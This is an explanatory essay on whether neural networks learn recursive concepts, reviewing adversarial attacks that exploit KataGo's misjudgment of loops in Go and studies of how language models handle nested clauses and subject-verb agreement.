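One reply is that a good Go player rarely needs an exact count of liberties. In a fight, the player needs to know how many moves the opponent must make to capture a group, which players call its fighting liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. Before the opponent can safely play at the other, they need an extra move to protect the stone that will go there. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties.

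The number of fighting liberties can also depend on which neighbour the group is fighting. A group might have four against one neighbour and six against another, because some of the opponent's preparatory moves are necessary in only one of the fights. A network that learns from the results of games will tend to learn this vaguer quantity, and it may well do so with a collection of heuristics. Not finding an exact liberty count inside the network wouldn't show that it plays badly.

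The reply doesn't explain the errors with loops, though it is right about what networks should learn and gives a good reason not to treat every miscount as a missing concept. When Wang and colleagues opened a loop by changing a stone or two, the prospects of every group and the best moves stayed the same, so the fighting liberties can hardly have changed enough to justify a completely different evaluation. In the games that KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning was often still above 99 percent when the loop was one move from capture, even though no reasonable count of fighting liberties would show that such a group was safe.

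Fighting liberties depend on the same recursive concept as the exact count. A player still has to know which stones survive or are captured together, and a loop doesn't take twice as many moves to capture just because there are two ways around it.

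## Go: whether more data or another architecture repairs the concept

Researchers have tried two ways to correct KataGo's misjudgment of loops. Adding loops to its training games should fix the problem if KataGo misjudges them because they are rare there. If the cause is instead convolution, as Wu's idea about counts travelling round a loop suggests, a network built on attention should do better.

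### Adding loops to the training games

In December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games began to start from hand-written positions based on the original attack. Go players online then found other kinds of loop, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million more training steps, but that adversary never beat KataGo's December 2023 network.

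KataGo had therefore learned to handle the loops that this adversary makes. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks to find out whether KataGo could judge other loops. The first two rows of the table are earlier results from Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the total computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train the network it attacked.

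| KataGo network | Adversary's wins, 4,096 positions searched | Adversary's wins, 65,536 positions | Adversary's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the added loops | 97% | – | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |

The adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the loop in every game. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 65 percent against the December 2023 network to 3 percent against the May 2024 network.

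Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made bigger, oblong loops and won 75 percent of its games against the May 2024 network. It also won 35 percent of its games against the older December network at 65,536 positions, compared with 27 percent for the adversary trained against that network. So KataGo already misjudged the bigger loops in December, and the positions added in February didn't correct this.

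Each row involves a different adversary, so the rise from 47 to 75 percent doesn't show that KataGo got worse at judging loops. But it also doesn't suggest that new attacks were becoming much harder to find.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent may be too few games to learn from. In a second experiment, Tseng and colleagues took the network of June 2022 and had it play 18 percent of its training games against an adversary. Once the network had learned to win, they trained the adversary to beat it again, and they did this nine times. Training the network to defend itself took only 282 GPU-days in total (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while training the adversaries took 5,114.

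The network quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary when it searched 256 positions per move. But the next adversary usually found another way to win, mostly by changing the group inside the loop, which was large in some rounds, tiny in others and diamond-shaped in the last. A human player who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, because the inner group has few liberties and the defence is to capture it before the opponent captures the loop.

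The final adversary needed 26 percent as much computing power as the final network. Tseng and colleagues give the adversary's win rate as 90 percent in their summary, but don't state how much the network searched. The adversary won 59 percent of games when the network searched 4,096 positions and 42 percent when it searched 65,536.

They also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With 5 percent of the network's computing power, it learned to win 81 percent of games when the network searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. This adversary used bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. Opponents can't normally cut a bamboo joint, because if they play at one point in the gap, the owner connects at the other. The adversary let the network build a large loop with several of these joints, surrounded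 it, and threatened to cut one. The network connected, which used up a liberty it needed, and lost the loop on the next move. It could have saved the loop by capturing one of several loose stones nearby.

Loops were common in this training, so a shortage of them can't fully explain the error. A lack of variety could still explain it, because each adversary tended to repeat one kind of loop. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or against a population of different players instead of a single copy of the same network. The nine rounds also made the network somewhat weaker overall. The original won 66 percent of its games against the final version when both searched 4,096 positions.

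### A rule that almost never matters

One of the new attacks involved no loops and exploited positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The table shows how this rule can matter, using three neighbouring points in a row, p, q and r. Black stones occupy all the other points next to p and q, and white stones occupy those next to r.

| | p | q | r |
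|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | White | empty |
| White plays at p | White | White | empty |
| Black plays at r and captures two stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White wants to capture back at q | empty | White | empty |

The last board is the same as the first, so White's final move is illegal. Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack, because White gives away two stones for nothing. White could have avoided it by playing at r instead of p. In games against the adversary, KataGo made this mistake where it needed to recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life.

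The attack beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It worked less well when KataGo searched more, because the danger is only two or three moves ahead.

KataGo's code marks the moves that superko currently forbids and passes them to the network. But when White plays at p, the illegal move is still two moves away, so the network has to predict the repetition itself. It apparently doesn't, because its predictions for these positions don't change under a different superko rule.

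The choice of superko rule affects the best move in fewer than one position in a thousand. The same shape also comes up in ordinary games, where the moves usually happen in a different order and the shape is harmless, so always treating it as harmless is a very good heuristic. Superko can't explain the whole mistake, though, because the gift would gain White nothing even without the rule.

Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training as well, and the adversary then lost all 200 of its test games. That result shows only that the old attack stopped working, since KataGo had lost to the bigger loops after a similar repair.

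### Replacing convolution with attention

To test whether convolution causes the error, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into small squares (here 2×2 points) and treats each as a token. The network had 16 layers, received the same inputs as KataGo's, and learned only from its own games. When the program searched 32,768 positions per move, its estimated strength was just below the highest rating a human has reached.

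The new program also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, traces its one loss to the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that earlier programs also played badly. KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on hand-made positions, which the new program's training didn't include. The professional who had beaten it agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch and lost. Extra examples can evidently repair some rare weaknesses.

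The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against the new program when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 positions per move, a setting at which the program is probably stronger than any human. Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo by hand, also used a loop to beat the transformer. The retrained adversary did well against a convolutional network trained for comparison too, so the flaw it exploited isn't unique to transformers.

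A network can therefore make this error without convolution. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, and they suspect self-play. But their result doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer can also learn to pass counts between neighbouring squares, which would fail on loops in the same way. Attention makes other methods possible, but training may not produce them.

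Sixteen layers could also be too few. The construction by Merrill and Sabharwal described earlier needs 36 layers to answer every question about connections on a full board, although other methods might need fewer. Tseng and colleagues reply that a network with too few layers should do much better on small boards. Their transformer still lost to loops on 13×13 boards, and they built an 11×11 position that it badly misjudged. These results are good evidence against this explanation if the network follows a loop stone by stone, but weaker evidence if it uses path doubling, because the number of layers needed then falls only slightly on smaller boards, to 32 for 11×11.

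### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, a design that combines convolution and attention (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). They trained two ten-block networks, each on a million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks placed among seven convolutional ones.

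| Test | Convolution only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging loops | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Successful attacks by the original adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

In the first test, each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The error is the average squared difference from the true result, so a confident wrong answer has an error of 4 and an undecided answer of 0 has an error of 1. The mixed network's error of 1.07 is about what it would get by being undecided about every loop, or by being confidently wrong about 27 percent of them and right about the rest. It made much smaller errors than the convolutional network but was far from reliable.

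The second test used 24 positions from the adversary's games against KataGo, all of which already contained a loop. The adversary played each position 30 times against both networks.

For ladders, the researchers froze the networks and trained a probe to predict from their activations whether the defender would escape. The defender escaped in half of the ladders, but the researchers counted unsure answers as wrong, so guessing could score below 50 percent. Attention suits ladders because a single layer can detect a distant stone in the ladder's path. As with any probe, the mixed network's higher score doesn't show that it uses this information when it plays.

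These results don't necessarily conflict with the failure of the vision transformer, because the mixed network was tested only against the original adversary, which had been trained against KataGo. The vision transformer also won nearly all its games against that adversary, and lost most games only after the adversary had been trained against it. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against their network, so the 23.91 percent may greatly understate how often a new attack would succeed.

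On 9×9 boards, Ju and colleagues compared networks of six blocks by playing them against several versions of KataGo. A network with only transformer blocks won 40 percent of its games, a purely convolutional one won 55 percent, and the best mixture of the two won 61 percent. Mixtures that began with a transformer block did badly, perhaps because attention is more useful once convolution has detected the local shapes.

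Attention may also have helped the network follow long loops. The purely convolutional network had about 20 layers that pass information between neighbouring points, which may have been too few for the longest loops. Three attention blocks would ease that limit even if they did nothing about double counting. KataGo's original network had 40 blocks and still misjudged loops, so easing the limit might help that network less.

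### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo still trains on games that volunteers generate on their own computers. In July 2026, its training site listed about 95 million games, including 133,000 from the previous week. If a few tenths of a percent of new games still start from positions with loops, KataGo gains a few hundred such games a week. Its strongest network at that time was still convolutional.

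KataGo released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, switched to the strongest of them and reports much better analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Its announcement doesn't mention loops, and greater overall strength isn't evidence that the new networks judge them correctly. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer and the convolutional network they compared it with both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made them stronger.

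The best-known attack seems to have stopped working in practice. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. Lantz, in *go lives* (2026), asked the Go teacher Nate Morse whether Shin had used a loop. Morse said no, and that the most obvious version of the attack would now fail. Morse thinks that loops became famous because they are easy to understand, and that KataGo probably has many other weaknesses that are harder to recognise.

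In the interview that Go Magic published, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because positions with loops can differ in too many ways. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, some of which they may share. Their eyes can be large or small, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. More training examples can cover most combinations, but some unusual combination with a large enough loop will still fool the network.

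### Many patches or a slowly learned concept

KataGo may have learned a separate correction for each kind of loop in its training. That would explain why training on one adversary's loops cut that adversary's win rate from 65 to 3 percent, while another adversary that made bigger loops won 75 percent of its games. It would also explain why an attack with a slightly different group inside the loop could defeat a network that had just learned to beat the previous version of the attack. A person who understands which stones live and die together doesn't have to learn each shape separately.

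Wu's work on a famous Go problem from the 1700s shows how well a network can learn a single exception. In this problem, a chain of more than a dozen stones has only one liberty left, but the opponent will lose a larger fight by capturing it too early. After its normal training, KataGo played this position very badly. Wu trained a version for a week on games that all started from the position, and it found promising moves that Wu hadn't seen in earlier analyses. Such training can produce expert play in one position without teaching the network a general rule for others.

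Alternatively, KataGo may be learning a general concept slowly because useful examples are scarce. Its first set of loop positions took several hundred million training steps to have much effect, while those added in February 2024 worked faster, as they would if the network already had part of the concept. But KataGo's network design had also changed in between, and the second adversary's loops were so alike that they may have been easier to learn.

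The remaining failures could also come from the general difficulty of Go. A network might recognise that a loop is a single group and still miscount the moves in a fight between several groups, as professionals sometimes do. This could explain some of the unusual combinations that Wu describes, but not the attacks by Tseng and colleagues, in which an amateur could see that capturing the small inner group would save the loop.

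The evidence so far favours the view that the network learned separate corrections rather than the general rule, mainly because it was still vulnerable to new variations after nine rounds with plenty of loops. This evidence would be weaker if those rounds had too little variety for any learner to find the rule. Researchers could test this by generating loops of many shapes, training the network on all but the largest, and then training a new adversary to attack it with large loops. A network that had learned the rule for which stones live or die together should resist the attack, because the rule is the same at every size.

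## Language: do models learn nesting or approximate it?

The equivalent of Go's large-loop test is easier to set up in language, because anyone can nest clauses more deeply than writers normally do, and the grammar stays the same at every depth.

### A grammar with four rules

These four rules generate the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog from the first section:

1. Sentence → NounPhrase Verb
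2. NounPhrase → the Noun
3. NounPhrase → the Noun Clause
4. Clause → that NounPhrase Verb

The arrow means "can consist of". A noun can be "rat", "cat" or "dog", and a verb can be "chased", "bit" or "escaped". Each line below applies one rule to the line above it and fills in the words.

```
Sentence
NounPhrase escaped                                        (rule 1)
the rat Clause escaped                                    (rule 3)
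the rat that NounPhrase bit escaped                       (rule 4)
the rat that the cat Clause bit escaped                   (rule 3)
the rat that the cat that NounPhrase chased bit escaped   (rule 4)
the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped      (rule 2)
```

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains that repeatedly expanding the symbols of a context-free grammar gives each sentence a tree structure, with the words as its leaves.

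Rules 3 and 4 make the grammar recursive, since each can lead back to the other. Linguists call the result centre-embedding, because each nested clause sits between a noun and the verb that belongs to it. The example sentence has two levels of nesting. A sentence with n levels starts with n + 1 nouns and ends with n + 1 verbs. The verbs match the nouns in reverse order, as closing brackets match opening ones.

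### Why a rule about word order usually works

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Finding a verb's subject requires the sentence's syntax tree. A simpler rule ignores the tree and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun before it.

| Start of sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | Correct verb | Verb by the nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | keys | keys | are | are |
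| The keys that the men hold | keys | men | are | are |
| The keys that the man holds | keys | man | are | is |

The nearest-noun rule fails only when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb, or a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb. Most sentences have neither, so the rule is a good heuristic for predicting text.

English questions offer a similar choice. English can form a question by moving the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) uses a harder example, "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which is ungrammatical.

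Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish between these rules, yet everyone who learns English ends up moving the main verb's auxiliary. He concluded that people must have an innate bias towards rules based on structure. Some linguists reply that children do hear such sentences, and others say that a general preference for simple explanations would be enough.

### Whether human grammar is recursive

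In 2002, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed that recursion is at the core of the human capacity for language. A common argument for this is that there is no longest sentence, because a speaker can always add another clause to a noun phrase. Clauses follow the same rules at every level, so a grammar with a maximum depth would need an arbitrary cut-off. On this view, people can't follow ten nested clauses because they run out of memory, not because they don't know the rule, just as they can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

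Critics doubt that a grammar with unlimited nesting describes what people know. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2007 study by Karlsson for the observation that natural language typically has no more than two levels of nesting. The linguist Daniel Everett has argued since 2005 that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no embedded clauses at all, though others dispute his reading of the data. In 1999, Christiansen and Chater trained a recurrent network on small artificial languages, and it had trouble with the same structures people do. They suggested that human limits might come from how people learn and process sentences, without an underlying grammar that allows unlimited nesting.

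Ordinary text can't settle this question for models either, because predicting such shallow nesting doesn't require a recursive rule.

### Training small networks on ambiguous examples

McCoy and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks would learn to form questions by moving the first auxiliary or the main one when the training data fitted both rules. They trained the networks either to copy a statement or to turn it into a question, using sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. The training data included statements to copy with a clause after the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never the matching questions, so both rules gave the same result for every question in the data.

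Which auxiliary the models moved depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. One design typically moved the main auxiliary in 78 percent of the test questions, while LSTMs did so in at most 5 percent. For another design, the figure ranged from 17 to 90 percent across copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

In a second task, the networks had to put sentences into the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", but making the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". Every network that read the words in order made the verb agree with the nearest noun almost every time. This included the networks that had moved the right auxiliary in the first task, so they had no general preference for rules based on sentence structure.

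The researchers also built tree-shaped networks, which combine words into phrases and those into larger phrases. The table shows how often each network followed the structural rule.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words in order | 1% | 4% |
| Reads words in order, with brackets marking the correct structure | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with the same simple branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
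| Tree-shaped, with the correct tree for every sentence | 99% | 94% |

Only the network given the correct trees chose the structural rule on both tasks. It could also learn the word-order rules when the examples required them, so its design biased it toward the structural rule without forcing that choice. But people had supplied the trees, which are most of what a learner has to discover. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning grammar from text as people do may require built-in structure.

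### Training for longer

That conclusion proved too strong. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers on the same two tasks and continued long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kind then rose slowly to an average of 80 percent, and several runs were nearly perfect. Earlier studies of transformers had reported figures below 20 percent. They missed this late generalisation, which researchers call grokking, because they stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences no longer improved.

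The extra training repeated the same examples, so it added no new evidence about questions. Something in the networks or the training method must have favoured the structural rule.

Murty and colleagues trained ten copies of a network at each of five depths, from two to ten layers, and those of medium depth were the most likely to learn the structural rule. Their calculations were also the closest to those of a tree-shaped network, in which the vector for a phrase depends only on the words inside it. But at every depth, the tree that best matched a network's calculations grew more like the correct one during training, even when the network ended up learning the wrong rule. Finding a roughly correct tree inside a network therefore doesn't show that its answers follow that tree.

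### Predicting every word

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) traced part of the preference for the structural rule to the training objective. They compared five objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. Only language modelling, where the network predicts every word of both the original sentence and the answer, led to the structural rule consistently. Models trained this way averaged about 75 percent accuracy on English questions, with some runs at 100 percent and others much lower.

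The closest alternative was almost the same as language modelling, but its loss counted only errors in the answer, not those in the original sentence. It reached at most 60 percent on English questions, even after the researchers tried many network sizes, though one version matched language modelling on some other tasks. A recurrent network also began to move the right auxiliary when it was trained to predict every word. The failures that McCoy and colleagues found were therefore partly due to the training objective, not just the design of the networks.

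Agreement may explain the difference. The training data for questions included statements such as "my walrus by the yaks does read". A network that only has to copy this sentence can repeat "does" without identifying the subject, but one that has to predict "does" must identify the subject as "walrus", not "yaks". It can then use the same representation of the subject to form questions.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether the structural rule belongs to the simplest explanation of the whole data set. They wrote one grammar with nested phrases and others based on word order alone, then compared them by Bayes' rule:

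P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

Grammars can be scored by multiplying P(grammar), which is higher for simpler grammars, by P(data | grammar), which is higher for grammars that make the observed sentences likely. A grammar with phrases can define a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects, while a word-order grammar has to list more patterns separately. The grammar with phrases usually scored higher, and transformers then tended to learn the structural rule. They didn't learn that rule on a data set where a word-order grammar scored higher. This is a correlation across a few small data sets, but it fits the idea that a recursive rule can be easier to learn than a collection of heuristics if the data contain enough uses for it.

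### Both rules in one network

A network can also contain both rules at the same time. Ahuja and colleagues studied a network partway through training that moved the correct auxiliary in 30 percent of test questions. When they switched off one set of its attention heads, it moved the correct auxiliary every time. When they switched off a different set, it always moved the first auxiliary but still made no errors on familiar sentences.

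The researchers used 100 test examples to choose which heads to switch off, so the selection could have created the rules they found. But they found neither rule when they applied the same procedure to networks with random weights. They could still find both rules late in training, when the complete network mostly followed the structural one.

The original training set had 100,000 examples. When the researchers added 10,000 that fit only the structural rule, the network learned to form the questions correctly after a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a part of it that followed the word-order rule. A heuristic seems to persist in these networks only while it fits all the training data.

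All these results on questions come from sentences with at most one clause inside another. A network could pass the test by skipping a single clause that starts with "who" or "that", without any rule for a clause inside that clause. The studies show that transformers can come to rely on structure over word order, but not that they learn to apply the structural rule to its own output. Murty and colleagues trained networks on brackets nested up to ten levels deep and found the same late improvement, but their test strings only rearranged brackets within those ten levels.

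### Networks trained on synthetic grammars

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied much larger trees. They invented grammars that generate strings of up to 729 symbols, using only a few distinct symbols such as 1, 2 and 3. Each string starts as a single root symbol, and six rounds of expansion replace every symbol with two or three others. In one grammar, symbol 19 can become "17 18" or "18 16 18".

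These strings are hard to analyse because the same few digits can come from different symbols, and only distant parts of the string show which symbol produced them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person who knew the rules might need half an hour and some scratch paper to check one string. A simple grammar extracted from real English sentences was much easier, and networks with about 100,000 parameters could learn it.

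Twelve-layer transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to complete strings from the grammars correctly most of the time. The hardest grammar probably generates more than 10^80 strings, too many for the networks to have memorised. On the harder grammars, the networks did much better when attention depended on the distance between two symbols instead of on their absolute positions.

The standard way to analyse such a string is dynamic programming, which analyses short stretches first and stores the results for use in longer ones. In the sentence about the rat, "the dog" is a noun phrase, so "that the dog chased" is a clause, and "the cat that the dog chased" is therefore a noun phrase. Suppose a grammar has the rule a → b c. If the stretch from position k to i can form a b, and the stretch from i to j can form a c, then the stretch from k to j can form an a.

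Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of a similar method inside the networks. Linear probes could read from the last layer which phrases each symbol belonged to, although the training data contained only the strings. For the hardest grammar, accuracy in one of the better networks ranged from 100 percent for the smallest phrases to about 94 percent for the largest, compared with 45 to 71 percent in an untrained network. The information about a phrase was stored near its last symbol. Attention heads tended to link the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase next to it, and these are the pairs that dynamic programming has to combine.

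The training objective also mattered here. DeBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in missing symbols, represented small phrases very well but reached only 78 percent for the largest. A network can usually predict a missing symbol from the 20 or so around it, so it rarely needs the rest of the tree.

The evidence for dynamic programming comes from probes and attention patterns, not from interventions. The grammars also aren't recursive in the way English is, because each level has its own symbols, so no phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. A 12-layer network could learn six separate sets of rules, one for each round of expansion, which would leave it with no rule for a seventh round.

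A more direct test is to train a network on a grammar that reuses its symbols, then test it on deeper nesting. Lakretz and colleagues did this with recurrent networks and an extension of the bracket languages. The networks failed on strings nested more deeply than those they had trained on, even when the training strings had up to five levels. Shallow training data therefore can't be the only reason that networks fail to extend such rules.

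### Nested agreement in GPT-2

Language models trained on ordinary text have seen far more varied sentences. Lakretz and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, on two kinds of nested sentence:

- Short: "The keys that the man holds are …"
- Long: "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …"

The test at each verb was whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. For example, "holds" should be more likely than "hold" after "man". The test sentences varied in which nouns were singular and which were plural.

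On the short sentences, the largest model almost always got both verbs right. The long sentences had three extra words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", and for the inner verb all four models chose "hold" more often than the correct "holds".

The models did worse than chance, so something was pushing them towards the plural. In this sentence the singular subject "man" stands between two plural nouns, one of them right before the verb. The models also made more errors with singular subjects overall. When the inner subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular, they did better than chance. The errors therefore seem to come from both the nearest-noun heuristic and a preference for plural verbs. Nesting may have mattered mainly because it brought the nouns together.

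The models did better on the outer verb, although its subject was further away. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports the same pattern in an LSTM and offers an explanation. Very few units in that network could store whether a subject was singular or plural across long distances. While they did this for the outer subject, the network had no units left to do the same for the inner one, so it could handle only one long connection at a time. It is unknown whether GPT-2 fails for the same reason, because attention lets a transformer look up any earlier noun directly.

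### Instructions and practice

People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues took this as evidence that people process nested sentences in a way the models don't.

The comparison was unequal, however. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the human participants had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models received only the test sentence. In a 2022 reply, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt with example sentences, much less than the people had received. The models then outperformed the people and also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that participants may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

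The examples probably show the model what sort of text to predict, as instructions do for a person, since a few examples can hardly teach English agreement from scratch. Real writers make agreement errors in long sentences, so a model that imitates their text may predict errors too unless the prompt suggests otherwise. The model could also be using the examples as a template to copy, but this wouldn't easily explain its success at greater depths. Lampinen's result is therefore strong evidence that the tests without examples underestimated large models, but it doesn't show that the much smaller GPT-2 had the same ability.

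### Analysing sentences on request

Another approach is to ask a model about the structure of a sentence. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked models to do linguistic analyses and found that some were valid. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did better than the other models, and the researchers suspect that the written reasoning is why. A related study, *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023), prompted GPT-4 to produce and analyse recursive structures, both in language and outside it.

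A correct analysis shows that a model can apply the concept of nesting when asked, but not that it uses the concept when predicting ordinary text. The language models in the section on physics, for example, could state Newton's law but estimated most forces badly. Training data also contain linguistics textbooks with many standard examples, so new sentences are a much better test.

In 2025, Wei Liu and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, showed language models and 372 speakers of Chinese or English a single example of words being deleted from a sentence. The models and people then had to work out which words to delete from a new sentence. Both tended to delete complete phrases rather than arbitrary runs of neighbouring words. The task didn't mention phrases or use other grammatical terms, so both must have used some representation of phrases.

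Probabilities are less clear evidence. Mengkai Wang, in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 gave higher probabilities to grammatical centre-embedded sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did not separate the two as sharply as human judgements do. A sharp division would be surprising, because a grammatical sentence can still be improbable, for example if its topic is unusual.

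### Two levels of nesting in 2025

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave 31 models and several hundred people sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked, "Who did the student like?"

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% |
| o3 | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% |
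| Qwen-14B | 79% |
| People | 32% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25% |

Reasoning can't be turned off completely in OpenAI's reasoning models, so GPT-5 and o3 ran at the lowest reasoning setting. A higher setting didn't change their scores.

The human figure understates people's ability. Participants saw the words one at a time for 0.4 seconds each, with no chance to reread, and an answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. Each participant saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn from experience. The models had access to the whole sentence throughout.

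The question was also only about the innermost clause. The words "the teacher that the student liked" appear together and contain the answer, so a model could answer correctly without matching the outer nouns to their verbs. The 98 percent result is good evidence that the extra words don't confuse strong models, but weaker evidence that those models work out the whole structure.

### Up to six levels

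*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models with questions about every noun in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and half described unlikely events, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A reader can guess from knowledge of dogs and cats that the dog did the chasing, but needs the grammar to tell that the waiter delivered the mail.

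The table shows how well Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simple questions about who did what, with and without written reasoning.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
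| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, accuracy on implausible sentences fell by more than half, while accuracy on plausible ones fell much less. Claude evidently relied more on meaning as the structure became harder to follow. But its 43 percent accuracy on implausible sentences is far above guessing, since a sentence with six nested clauses has seven nouns and seven verbs. A partly correct analysis of the grammar, supplemented by knowledge of what usually happens, explains these results better than a reliable rule or no grammar at all.

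Some of the gap between plausible and implausible sentences may have other causes. The implausible sentences often use verbs with prepositions, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", which makes it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins. The verbs in the plausible version are "hit bumped fell over". The models did almost equally well on both kinds of sentence when the question was of the form "What did the entity that was chased do?", which depends heavily on the structure. If they had stopped using the structure, they should have done much worse on the implausible sentences here too.

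Madhusudan and colleagues also asked questions about causes and consequences, on which Claude scored about 60 percent at six levels of nesting, even with reasoning. They see this as a sign of a basic limit in processing structure. But without reasoning, Claude got only about half of these questions right with just one nested clause, so nesting can't be the main difficulty. Some of the expected answers were also debatable. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer was that the dog's involvement had no consequence.

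DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined in a similar way. Without reasoning, the three models' accuracy across all question types fell from about 80 percent at one level to between 24 and 52 percent at six. Much stronger models have since replaced them. By 2025, the leading models had little trouble with questions about two levels, but these results can't show how reliable late-2026 models are at six.

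### What human limits imply

People struggle with the same sentences too. Many English readers don't notice that a verb is missing from "The rat that the cat that the dog chased escaped". In 1999, Gibson and Thomas found that readers rated sentences with this kind of gap about as acceptable as the complete versions. Yet the same readers easily understand "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". It also has two nested clauses, but they come at the end, so readers never have to remember several nouns before reaching their verbs.

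Madhusudan and colleagues gave their questions to 24 volunteers. On plausible sentences, the volunteers were right 83 percent of the time at one level of nesting, 67 percent at two, 39 percent at three and 72 percent at four. Each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the rise at four levels probably reflects an easier sentence. The study is too small to show that people use a different method from the models, but the volunteers did make many errors at depths where the models also fail.

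People also fail at three levels of nesting, but defenders of recursive grammar still credit them with the rule, because a person with a pencil and enough time can match each verb to its noun. By the same standard, failure at that depth doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. A fair test should give people and models the same help and check what kind of errors remain. Errors caused by limited memory should become more common with depth whatever the words mean, while errors caused by a heuristic should favour, for example, the nearest noun or the most plausible event.

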